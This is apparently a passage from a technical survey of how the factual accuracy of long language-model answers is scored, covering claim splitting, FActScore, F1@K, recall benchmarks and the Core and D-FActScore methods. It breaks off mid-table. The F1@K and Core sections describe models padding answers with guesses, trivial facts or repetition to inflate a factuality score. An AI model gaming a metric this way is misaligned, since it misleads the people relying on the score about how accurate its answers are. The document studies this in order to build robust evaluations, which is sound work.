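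A further experiment by Hu and colleagues gives better evidence about the effect of text length. They joined labelled sentences from Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of five sentences, F1 rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. At every length, the best result came from using no more claims than there were sentences, which is a much coarser split than FActScore uses.

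Hu and colleagues summarise the trade-off in two formulas:

accuracy without splitting = *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

accuracy with splitting = *A*(part) × (1 − *E*)

Here *A* is the verifier's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, *e* is the error from one search, and *E* is the combined error from splitting and from many searches. Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 20%. A weak verifier that judges 60% of whole texts and 80% of parts correctly would improve from 57% to 64% with splitting. A strong one that judges 85% and 90% correctly would drop from 81% to 72%. Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* or *E*, so the formulas explain the pattern after the fact but can't predict when splitting will help.

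### How small mistakes add up

The formulas use the verifier's accuracy on an average part. But a sentence has several parts, and the verifier can make a mistake on each of them. Under a common rule, a sentence passes only if all its parts pass. If a true sentence has *k* parts, and each part passes with probability *s*, the chance that the evaluator wrongly rejects the sentence is

1 − *s*^*k*.

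With *s* = 0.95 and *k* = 4, this is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The rate rises quickly with the number of parts:

| Chance that a true part passes | 1 part | 2 parts | 4 parts | 8 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.0% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 33.7% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% |

The calculation assumes that mistakes on different parts are independent. In practice they often share a cause, such as a search that finds nothing about the subject, and then the evaluator wrongly rejects fewer true sentences. If all four parts always passed or failed together, that rate would be only 5%.

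To judge true sentences as well after splitting them, a verifier has to be considerably better at judging the parts than the whole sentences. If it accepts 90% of true sentences whole, it must accept at least 97.4% of true parts to match that rate when each sentence is split into four.

Requiring every part to pass helps catch false sentences. If the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of false parts and correctly accepts 95% of true ones, a sentence with one false part and three true ones passes only 8.6% of the time (0.10 × 0.95³). A verifier that reads the sentence whole might overlook the false detail much more often. Whether splitting improves verdicts overall depends on how many false sentences it catches and how many true ones it wrongly rejects.

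A score that counts each part separately avoids the penalty. With *s* = 0.95, an average of 3.8 of the four true parts pass, so the sentence's expected score is 95%. That figure would be the same for two parts or eight, whether or not the verifier's mistakes are independent. The mistakes still make an accurate text look 5% wrong.

### Short claims with the evidence supplied

The effect appears in the results of Liu and colleagues, who tested TriQua, their method of splitting text into triples with qualifiers, on short claims. The claims came from ClearFacts, Seo and colleagues' corrected set of verification examples, which supplies the evidence for each claim. A claim split by TriQua counted as supported only if all its parts were supported. The table shows F1 averaged over the supported and unsupported classes, for two sizes of the same current model.

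| Method | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claim judged whole | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Judging the claim whole also gave the best overall result with the three other models tested. The smaller Qwen model accepted 80.8% of the supported claims when it judged them whole, but only 73.4% with TriQua, which splits them. It caught about 96% of the unsupported claims either way.

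Liu and colleagues examined 50 claims labeled as supported in the dataset that TriQua rejected but the smaller Qwen model accepted when it checked them whole. TriQua was too strict about a paraphrase or a reasonable inference in 20 cases, and split the claim badly in only four. In another 23, the original claim was flawed, for example because it overstated the evidence, so TriQua had arguably found a real error. The true gap between the methods may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores, although Liu and colleagues were judging their own method and examined only this kind of disagreement.

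ClearFacts also favours the unsplit method by supplying the evidence. When an evaluator has to search, a small claim can give a more precise query and find a passage that a query for the whole sentence would miss. With the evidence supplied, splitting loses this possible advantage but still has the drawback of requiring several judgments.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tests how much it matters that each part of a claim is matched with its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues split 399 complex claims from Twitter posts about breaking news into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled whether each part was true. A language model then judged the original claim. In one setting, the prompt listed each part with its own marked evidence. In another, it repeated all the evidence for the claim after every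 part.

Splitting improved the verdicts significantly only when each part had its own evidence. Repeating the full evidence for each part did not help and often made the results worse, on these claims and on two other datasets. TriQua's test on ClearFacts resembles the repeated setting, because the verifier checks every part against the same supplied evidence. The measured benefit of matched evidence is an upper limit, because people selected the passages and the main experiment also gave the model the correct verdict on each part. An automatic search would match evidence to claims less reliably.

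When Akhter and colleagues replaced the correct verdicts on the parts with predicted ones, marking a part as unverified damaged the final verdict much less than confidently giving the wrong answer. An evaluator that merges "refuted" and "not enough information" before combining the parts loses this distinction.

### When an answer leaves something out

Splitting an answer into claims lists what the answer says, which helps little if the verdict also depends on what it leaves out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by giving language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer to label as supported, partially supported or unsupported. Correct but incomplete answers counted as partially supported.

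On questions about common misconceptions, splitting the candidate answer into claims worked at least as well as judging it whole. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 97.5% accurate with splitting and 94.5% without. Splitting did worse on a dataset where half of the candidate answers were incomplete. Claude Opus 4.6 was 77.8% accurate when it split the candidate answer and 85.0% when it judged the answer whole. Its accuracy rose to 97.5% when it split the reference answer and looked for each part in the candidate, which used 28% more tokens than judging the candidate whole.

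The test suits that last method, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by listing only half of the reference content. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness, splitting the candidate worked better than judging it whole for every model. What is best to split therefore depends on how complete an answer has to be.

### Splitting only the complex sentences

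If splitting helps with complex text and hurts with simple text, an evaluator could decide sentence by sentence. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, do this by looking at how the things named in a sentence are connected. Their method works as follows:

1. A model removes sentences that nobody could check and replaces pronouns in the rest.
2. For each remaining sentence, the model lists pairs of entities that the sentence links, such as a person and a prize. These pairs form a graph, with entities as points and links as lines.
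3. The program searches the web with the whole sentence and collects ten snippets.
4. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence whole.
5. Otherwise, the verifier judges each link separately, with the full sentence still in view. One refuted link makes the sentence refuted, and the sentence is supported if every link is.
6. If no link is refuted but some are undecided, the model groups the undecided links, writes a fuller claim for each group, and searches again. The verifier judges these new claims, and the rule from step 5 applies to them. If neither outcome follows, the verdict is "not enough information".

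For example, the verifier would check "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" as a whole because its graph is small and connected. It would split "The museum opened in 1990 and the library closed in 2005" and check the two parts separately because they are not connected in the graph. It would also split a sentence about a bridge designed by an engineer who trained at a college founded by a duke born in 1820, because its graph has a chain of four links.

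To test the method, Wang and colleagues built FastFact-Sent from the human-annotated claims in FaStfact's benchmark. They matched each claim to the sentence it came from, and GPT-5.1 checked the matches. Two people reviewed 500 of these decisions and agreed with 97.4% and 95.2% of them. FastFact-Sent contains 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 responses. About 37% of the sentences that ElementCheck extracted from these responses had graphs complex enough to need splitting.

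Wang and colleagues tried five models, and ElementCheck had the best average result with each. The measure they used multiplies balanced accuracy by the share of sentences that receive a verdict. It puts methods that split all the text into claims at a disadvantage, because a program has to match those claims back to the original sentences by similarity, and a sentence counts as missed if no claim is similar enough. The accuracy columns below avoid this problem by using only the 2,468 sentences that all three methods covered. The costs are averages over the full dataset, and all the results in the table are for GPT-4o-mini.

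| Method | Balanced accuracy, two verdicts | Balanced accuracy, three verdicts | Model calls per response | Searches per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 73.8% | 57.1% | 26 | 21 |
| VeriScore | 74.4% | 51.8% | 45 | 34 |
| FaStfact | 65.1% | 48.0% | 23 | 5 |

ElementCheck is no better than VeriScore at separating supported sentences from the rest, but it is better at distinguishing refuted sentences from those without enough evidence, and it needs 43% fewer model calls. FaStfact needs even fewer calls but is less accurate here.

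The shape of the graph matters little. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which 37% of sentences to split. Choosing by the graph rule gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 65.1% to 65.7% for choosing by sentence length, by number of entities or at random.

The second search matters much more. In a version without the graph rule, adding the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences accepted from 95% to 89%. Collecting 20 snippets instead of 10 in the first search did not help. These results fit Akhter and colleagues' finding that the benefit comes from evidence matched to the doubtful part.

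Methods that split every sentence can do equally well if they keep enough context. On the same sentences, ElementCheck averaged 68.8% with two verdicts, DnDScore 68.7%, and VeriFact, which adds missing context to extracted claims, 69.6%. With three verdicts, DnDScore was three points ahead of ElementCheck. The graph rule's main benefit is that it cut the share of sentences needing a second search from 58.6% to 21.4% with no loss of balanced accuracy.

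### Learning how finely to split

Another approach is to let the verifier's behaviour determine the size of the claims. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, call this dynamic decomposition. They measure a claim's size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact has size 0 and one with four has size 2. They built test claims of different sizes by repeatedly joining pairs of atomic facts from the FActScore biographies.

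Llama 3 8B with retrieved evidence was most confident when checking one fact at a time, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident with four. However, the smaller model's average confidence barely changed with the number of facts, varying by only about 0.002.

Dynamic decomposition trains a small program to decide whether to split a claim in two. After each split, the verifier checks the new claims, and the program receives a reward equal to the change in the verifier's confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". The program repeats this process on the new claims until it leaves them all unsplit. In one example, FActScore's method splits a passage about a surfer's head injury, break from the sport and comeback into at least seven claims, while dynamic decomposition splits it into three.

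Training on confidence avoids the need for a correct label on every new claim. Confidence was also a good guide to accuracy across Lu and colleagues' test conditions, with a correlation of 0.88. But a program that learns to raise confidence will not necessarily raise accuracy. These are the results for claims with four facts, with Llama 3 8B as the verifier and Wikipedia passages as evidence:

| Source of the claims | Method | Average confidence | Accuracy |
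|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | FActScore's prompt | 0.622 | 48.3% |
| PerplexityAI | Dynamic decomposition | 0.633 | 66.4% |
| ChatGPT | FActScore's prompt | 0.616 | 84.4% |
| ChatGPT | Dynamic decomposition | 0.644 | 65.2% |

Accuracy on ChatGPT's claims drops by 19 points here, although Lu and colleagues describe the change as a negligible improvement. The drop is probably because dynamic decomposition accepts more claims. In other settings, several of the older methods scored exactly 83.5% on the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% on the PerplexityAI claims, presumably because they rejected everything. If so, only about 17% of the ChatGPT claims are true, compared with 61% of the PerplexityAI claims, and a more lenient method would lose accuracy on the ChatGPT claims and gain it on the PerplexityAI claims. The earlier calculation predicts that a method that splits claims into fewer parts will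 be more lenient, and it applies here because Lu and colleagues also require every part to pass.

This leniency becomes extreme on long responses. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) applied dynamic decomposition to Bing Chat answers averaging 352 tokens. The method split each answer into fewer than two claims on average. It accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. Its F1 of 67.6 was still the highest in the paper's comparison, but labeling every answer "supported" would have scored about 69.

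Magomere and colleagues instead trained a small model to write the claims. Its reward depended on whether the verifier reached the right verdict and whether the claims were complete, checkable and clear on their own. When they rewarded only the output format and the verifier's results, the model went from 5.1 claims per FELM response before training to about 3.4. When they also rewarded claim quality, it wrote 5.2.

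Training a model to split text into claims has not solved the problem of giving one verdict on a long response. Averaged over six sets of texts, the trained model reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 69.6% for VeriScore's prompt on the same untrained model. Most of the gain came from short biographical passages. On FELM, VeriScore's prompt did three points better, and on the Bing Chat answers the trained model reached only 55.5%, not far above guessing.

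### When the goal is a finer score

A long-form evaluator usually needs a score for the whole response, and the results for scores look different. Liu and colleagues found that counting TriQua's triples and qualifiers separately in biographies reduced the average error by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points for all five models they tested.

The methods also rank differently on the two tasks. RefChecker's plain triples gave the worst overall verdicts on short claims with every model, but with three of the five models, its biography scores were closer to the human scores than VeriScore's were. A poor result on short claims is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a method of scoring long text. The biography results don't prove that RefChecker's scores are better in general, because the human scores favour small units.

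Flawed splitting may also do less damage when a response is scored by its share of supported claims than when every claim must pass. In a response with a hundred claims, a mistake on one claim moves the share by one percentage point, but it can reverse the verdict if every claim must pass. *VetScore* (2026), an evaluator for long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual check of 120 text segments. Eleven of them had splitting problems, such as a slight change of meaning or an unclear pronoun. Correcting these and rerunning the evaluation changed the combined score by an average of 0.07 in the affected segments, or 0.006 across all 120. This result is consistent with the arithmetic, though the sample is small and most of the problems were minor.

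## Combining verdicts into a score

FEVER uses a fixed list of claims, so its score only has to count correct verdicts. A model writing long text chooses its own claims, so it can raise the share that are supported by being more accurate, but also by writing less, sticking to obvious facts, repeating itself or declining hard prompts. The scoring formula determines which of these strategies raise the final score.

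### One label for the whole response

The simplest approach is to call a response correct only if every claim in it is correct. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole response is right then depends on its length:

| Claims in the response | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% (0.95³⁰) |
| 100 | 0.6% |

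The claims are equally reliable in every row, so this label mostly measures how much the model wrote. A rule this strict may suit dosing instructions, where any mistake could be dangerous, but it is not very informative for an encyclopedia-style answer.

### The FActScore formula

FActScore uses a share instead. For a response *y* with a list of atomic facts *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

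*f*(*y*) = (1 / |*A*|) × Σ 1[*a* is supported by *C*].

The sum runs over every fact *a* in the list, and the bracket equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers.

This average gives every response the same weight, whatever its length. If a model writes one biography with 10 facts, all supported, and another with 90 facts, half of them supported, its FActScore is 75%. Pooling all 100 facts would give 55%.

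Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

- Whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate.
- Every fact is equally important.
- Statements in the source do not conflict or overlap.

The first and third assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but sources on the open web often conflict, as with the two sets of smartphone figures. The second assumption is doubtful even for biographies, since getting someone's profession wrong is usually worse than getting the year of a minor award wrong.

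### Refusals and short answers

The label counts that Min and colleagues published include refusals, so they show how the scores change when a refusal counts as zero:

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, answered prompts only | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score with refusals counted as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT shrinks from about 16 points to 8 when refusals are counted as zero instead of being left out. Neither method is clearly right, because leaving refusals out rewards a model for avoiding hard subjects, while counting them as zero treats an honest refusal like a biography with no supported facts.

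Factual precision also falls as responses get longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of the same 183 people at five lengths, changing only the requested word count. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

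The 100-word biographies have higher precision, but if the number of facts grows in proportion to the word count, the 500-word versions contain nearly five times as many correct facts and more than eight times as many errors. Which length is better depends on why someone is reading the biography.

Zhao and colleagues also tested why precision falls. They changed facts in the first sentence of each biography, such as the date of birth, and had the model continue. Precision in the rest of the text barely changed, from 90.8% to 91.2%. An unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported, but the effect soon disappeared. Precision fell faster when the model kept writing about one subject than when it covered several, so they concluded that the model was running out of facts it had learned well. These tests are better evidence than the position of errors alone, though a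 wrong birthday is unlikely to affect what a model writes about someone's career. An early mistake about the person's profession might cause more errors.

### F1@K and the choice of K

Factual recall would show what a short answer leaves out, but measuring it requires some idea of what the answer should contain. VeriScore reduces this to a number, *K*, which is how many supported claims a response needs for full recall. Song and colleagues took this method, called F1@K, from SAFE. If *S* is the number of supported claims in a response and |*C*| is the number of all its claims, then

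precision *P* = *S* / |*C*|

recall *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0.

A model's VeriScore for a type of task is the average F1@K of its responses. The paper's formula for *S* divides by the number of claims, but this must be a mistake, because the text describes *S* as a count and the formula for precision already divides by that number.

For example, response A makes 10 claims, of which 9 are supported, and response B makes 40, of which 32 are supported.

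| | Precision | F1@K with *K* = 20 | F1@K with *K* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 90% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Response B | 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With *K* = 20, A's recall is only 9/20, so B scores much higher. With *K* = 8, both have full recall, and A scores higher because of its precision. The ranking changes between *K* = 10 and *K* = 11.

Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims across all models' responses in a domain, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose a third response to the same prompt has 8 claims. The median of 8, 10 and 40 is 10, and A scores 0.90 to B's 0.89. If the third response has 20 claims, the median is 20 and B scores higher.

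F1@K can also reward guessing. When a response has no more than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (|*C*| + *K*). Suppose *K* = 20 and A's writer adds ten guesses, four of which are right. Precision drops from 90% to 65%, but F1@K rises from 0.60 to 0.65. A model trained to maximise this score could learn to pad short answers with claims that are more likely wrong than right.

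A single *K* also doesn't account for some questions needing more facts than others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriFact* that a fixed *K* can overestimate coverage on simple questions and underestimate it on complex ones. Because F1@K only counts supported claims, a response can also get full recall without answering the question.

### Comparing a response with reference facts

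Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead listed facts that a good answer might contain. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 prompts. For 649 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they had four language models write answers and kept the facts that their evaluator found to be supported. For the other 447, which are questions from Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, they extracted the facts from highly rated human answers. Recall is the share of these reference facts that a response covers.

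Recall can reveal omissions that precision misses. When a user asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied that English was the most widely spoken language but that the country had no official one at the federal level. The response had a precision of 100%, but its recall was 33.7% because it never explained why.

The results also show how much recall depends on who wrote the reference answers. These are six of the twelve models tested, all now old:

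| Model | Precision, chatbot prompts | Recall, chatbot prompts | Precision, Reddit | Recall, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o* | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash* | 85.5% | 70.7% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B* | 78.8% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.1% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 83.6% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 17.5% |

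The asterisks mark models whose recall on the chatbot prompts may be inflated because some reference facts came from their own answers. The inflation could be large. GPT-4o leads Mistral 24B by almost 16 points when models wrote the reference answers, but trails it by a point when people did. Llama 3.1 405B likewise falls behind Mistral 123B on the Reddit questions.

No model covered more than 17.5% of the facts in the human answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of human answers. Forum answers may also include digressions that a good response could skip, so a response that covered 17.5% of the facts didn't necessarily miss more than four fifths of what the reader needed.

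Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, try to separate the necessary facts from the rest. They retrieve documents about the prompt and extract reference facts from them. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to 0–1 and combine them into a weight. The response's recall is the total weight of the reference facts it covers divided by the total weight of all the reference facts.

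For example, suppose a response is scored against two reference facts and the two ratings count equally. One fact is rated 5 and 5, for a weight of 2, and the other is rated 3 and 2, for a weight of 0.75. A response that covers only the first fact has an ordinary recall of 50% but a weighted recall of 73%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full set. Their unweighted results also show that making more claims can raise recall only slightly. On LongFact questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per response and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini's recall was 44.4%, compared with 42.6% for GPT-4o mini, and its precision was ten points lower.

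The paper's results are mixed, although it concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. On biographies, no model's precision exceeded 14.1%, far below what even ChatGPT scored in 2023. The reference sets for biographies averaged only 11.4 facts, so the retrieved evidence was probably too limited to confirm many true claims.

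### Required content in GAMUT

A list of reference facts works poorly for prompts that have many equally good answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues dropped such prompts, including one asking for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark designed to handle them.

GAMUT has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question about a photo of jollof rice asks what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. For each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro researched and drafted a description of a complete answer, which human annotators checked and revised. The description can include single facts, lists in which every item is required, lists from which a few examples are enough, steps that must come in order, and relationships between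 things.

Fixed rules turn each description into yes-or-no checks, about 15 per question. For instance, if a good answer should name some dishes from a list of seven, one check tests whether the response names at least two. Seven less important checks, one per dish, give extra credit for each dish named. Every check belongs to one of three tiers: critical, valuable or context.

A language model then decides whether the response meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. With *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* as the counts of these four verdicts, the score for a tier is

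(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*).

GAMUT's final score is a weighted average of its tier scores, with 60% of the weight on the critical tier, 30% on valuable and 10% on context. A response that meets four of six critical checks and misses the other two scores 4/6, or 0.67, for that tier. If it contradicts one of those two instead of missing it, the score falls to 2/7, or 0.29. Saying nothing scores 0 and contradicting everything scores −1, so GAMUT, unlike F1@K, scores a refusal higher than a wrong answer.

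Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows five of them, with scores multiplied by 100. In the text-only version, the question names the subject of the photograph.

| Model | Score with photo | Checks missed | Checks contradicted | Text-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 29.2% | 4.1% | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 38.6% | 2.6% | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 32.6% | 5.2% | 62.1 |
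| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 42.0% | 4.5% | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 68.3% | 8.3% | 17.7 |

All the models omitted far more than they got wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest checks but missed more of them than Gemini 3.1 Pro or its own predecessor did. Without photographs, it also scored below that predecessor. A test of precision alone could easily have made it look like the best of the five.

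When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the ranking of the 14 models stayed the same and no score moved by more than two points, so bias in the judging is unlikely. The checks themselves could still favour the facts that Gemini models tend to mention, because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them before people revised them.

GAMUT also can't replace a precision score, because it ignores claims that none of its checks cover. Naming a dish outside the list of seven doesn't change the score, even if the dish doesn't exist. A response that met every check could include a page of invented claims and still get full marks, as long as none of them contradicted a check.

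### The case for leaving recall out

Liu and colleagues measure only precision in TriQua. They acknowledge that this can inflate the scores of short responses, but argue that choosing *K* or a set of reference facts makes the evaluation more subjective. The results above support their concern. A small change in *K* can reverse a ranking, and GPT-4o's recall can be 77% or 17% depending on the prompts and the source of the reference facts.

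Using precision alone still amounts to choosing a *K*, because it ranks any two responses exactly as F1@K would with *K* = 1. This treats a single supported claim as a complete answer, which for most long-form tasks is a worse assumption than any reasonable *K*. Precision is enough for the TriQua experiments on biographies, which compare it with human precision scores. But it is a poor basis for choosing between models, because a model can score well by making very few claims.

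### Repeated and trivial claims

A model can also inflate its precision by adding obviously true statements. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, give the example of a biography that says "Biden is a human" ten times. To see how far this could go, they trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write biographies full of trivial facts or repetition.

Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to count before the verifier judges them. It works as follows:

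1. An existing method, such as FActScore's, splits the response into claims.
2. Someone writes, or a language model generates, a few statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous".
3. A model estimates how likely each claim is to be true given those statements. The claim's weight is −log *P*, where *P* is that probability. A claim that is 90% likely gets a weight of about 0.1, and one that is 1% likely gets about 4.6.
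4. A program chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. It also limits how many of them may fail to follow from the original text.

Claims that follow from the generic statements drop out. If several claims say the same thing, only one remains. From "Michael Collins was a pilot" and three increasingly specific claims about his role on Apollo 11, Core should keep only the most specific. These are the FActScores with and without Core:

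| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to be trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than ordinary Mistral with text that contained almost no information. Repetition raised GPT-2's score less, probably because the model produced too few true facts to repeat.

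Jiang and colleagues also falsified about half of the supported facts in some biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never with Core.

Core can lower the scores of honest text. In a test on medical questions, it reduced the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. This may be partly because Core favours specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. If a text gave the wrong year for Apollo 11, it would score three out of four without Core, because the three vaguer claims about Collins would still pass. Core would keep only the claim with the year, so the score would be zero.

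Padding seems to be a minor problem when models haven't been trained to exploit the score. When Wanner and colleagues applied Core to the biographies in their DnDScore study, most FActScores changed by less than two percent. The exception was the method that adds context before splitting, whose score fell by almost four percent. TriQua has a simpler safeguard, counting identical triples and qualifiers only once. This removes repetition created by the extraction but would miss paraphrases.

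Removing duplicates matters even more for F1@K, because otherwise twenty paraphrases of one true claim would have perfect precision and, at *K* = 20, perfect recall. Core doesn't penalize responses for making too few claims, so a response with one specific, correct claim still scores 100%.

### Giving important claims more weight

Core's weights measure how informative a claim is, which may have little to do with what the reader asked. If someone asks how many planets the solar system has, "eight" matters more than any detail about Neptune's moons. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether factuality scores reflect such differences in importance.

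GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then made two altered versions of each answer, one with the most important information removed and one with it falsified. In one falsified answer, Geronimo belongs to the Sioux instead of the Apache. GPT-4o also labelled the claims in each answer as vital, okay or less important, and drew up a separate list of vital facts from source documents. The table shows the results for questions with a single correct answer.

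| Measure | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Removing the answer to the question slightly raised FActScore. Counting only vital claims made falsified answers much easier to detect, but only the recall of vital facts detected the missing information.

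The measure in the last row separates true from false answers most sharply, but it also flags 45% of the original answers. Some of these probably contain errors. Others may be correct answers that the source documents didn't fully support, so the measure is too strict for an automatic pass-or-fail test.

Weighting helped much less with open-ended prompts such as "Tell me about George Washington". Falsifying the key information lowered FActScore by about five points and the precision of vital claims by about seven. GPT-4o labelled 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer as vital, compared with 4 of 22 for single-answer questions. A biography has no single most important fact, so one error among 11 vital claims still has little effect on the score.

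Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues leave open where numerical weights should come from. GAMUT, for example, uses 60%, 30% and 10%, chosen so that covering the critical content alone would earn roughly a passing score. But importance depends on the reader. Someone preparing an obituary needs the date of death, while someone deciding whether to hire a lawyer needs to know about a suspended licence. An evaluator can at least publish the unweighted score beside the weighted one, so readers can see how much the weights change the result.

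### What to report together

No single number captures all of this, so an evaluation should report at least factual precision, the number of claims per response, how often the model declines to answer, and how much of the required content it covers. The claim count should exclude duplicates, and coverage should include the prompts that the model declined. Two made-up models show why all four are useful:

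| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 95% | 85% |
| Claims per response | 10 | 40 |
| Prompts declined | 40% | 0% |
| Vital facts covered, over all prompts | 35% | 75% |
| Supported claims per 100 prompts | 570 | 3,400 |
| Unsupported claims per 100 prompts | 30 | 600 |

The last two rows follow from the first three. A law firm that has to check every statement before filing a document might choose model A, because each error is serious and its staff can research whatever the model leaves out. A student looking for an overview of an unfamiliar subject would probably learn more from model B, despite its 600 unsupported claims. If both chose by precision alone, they would choose model A, which scores 95% to model B's 85%.

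## Errors that appear only when claims are read together

Factual precision, recall and F1@K are all computed from verdicts on separate claims. A response can pass every check and still leave readers with a false belief, because readers also draw conclusions from how the claims fit together. For example, they assume that consecutive sentences about "Hanley" refer to the same man, and that a story's events happened in the order they are told.

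Each FEVER test item is a single claim with no surrounding passage, so the benchmark can't contain errors that appear only when claims are read together. A FEVER claim can state that one event caused another, but its label then covers the causal statement too. In a long response, several sentences may together imply a false idea that none of them states, and a claim extractor would then miss it.

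### Two people in one biography

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley written by Llama-2-13b-chat. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. The model combined their lives, so a reader would conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties. Every claim matches one of the two pages, even when the full name is written into it, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

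Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic facts.
2. The model groups the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about one person. The Hanley facts all go into one group. A text that clearly introduced two Hanleys would produce two.
3. For each group, a program finds the Wikipedia page that supports the most facts. It considers only people who appear in the five passages that the writer was given.
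4. The verifier checks every fact in the group against that page alone. The score is the share of all the facts that pass.

If seven of ten facts fit the swimmer and three fit the coach, the score falls from 100% to 70%. In another of Chiang and Lee's examples, a model attributed the school and physics degree of two other John Hemmings to the explorer John Hemming. The text's FActScore was 100%, but its D-FActScore was 71%.

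D-FActScore can still score a biography too highly when it badly mixes up two people. If every fact is true of at least one of them, the better-matching page supports at least half of the facts, so the score can't fall below 50% even though the person described never existed.

To test models on this problem, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography based only on those. Three annotators then labelled 100 biographies from each of three models:

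| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Separate biographies a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
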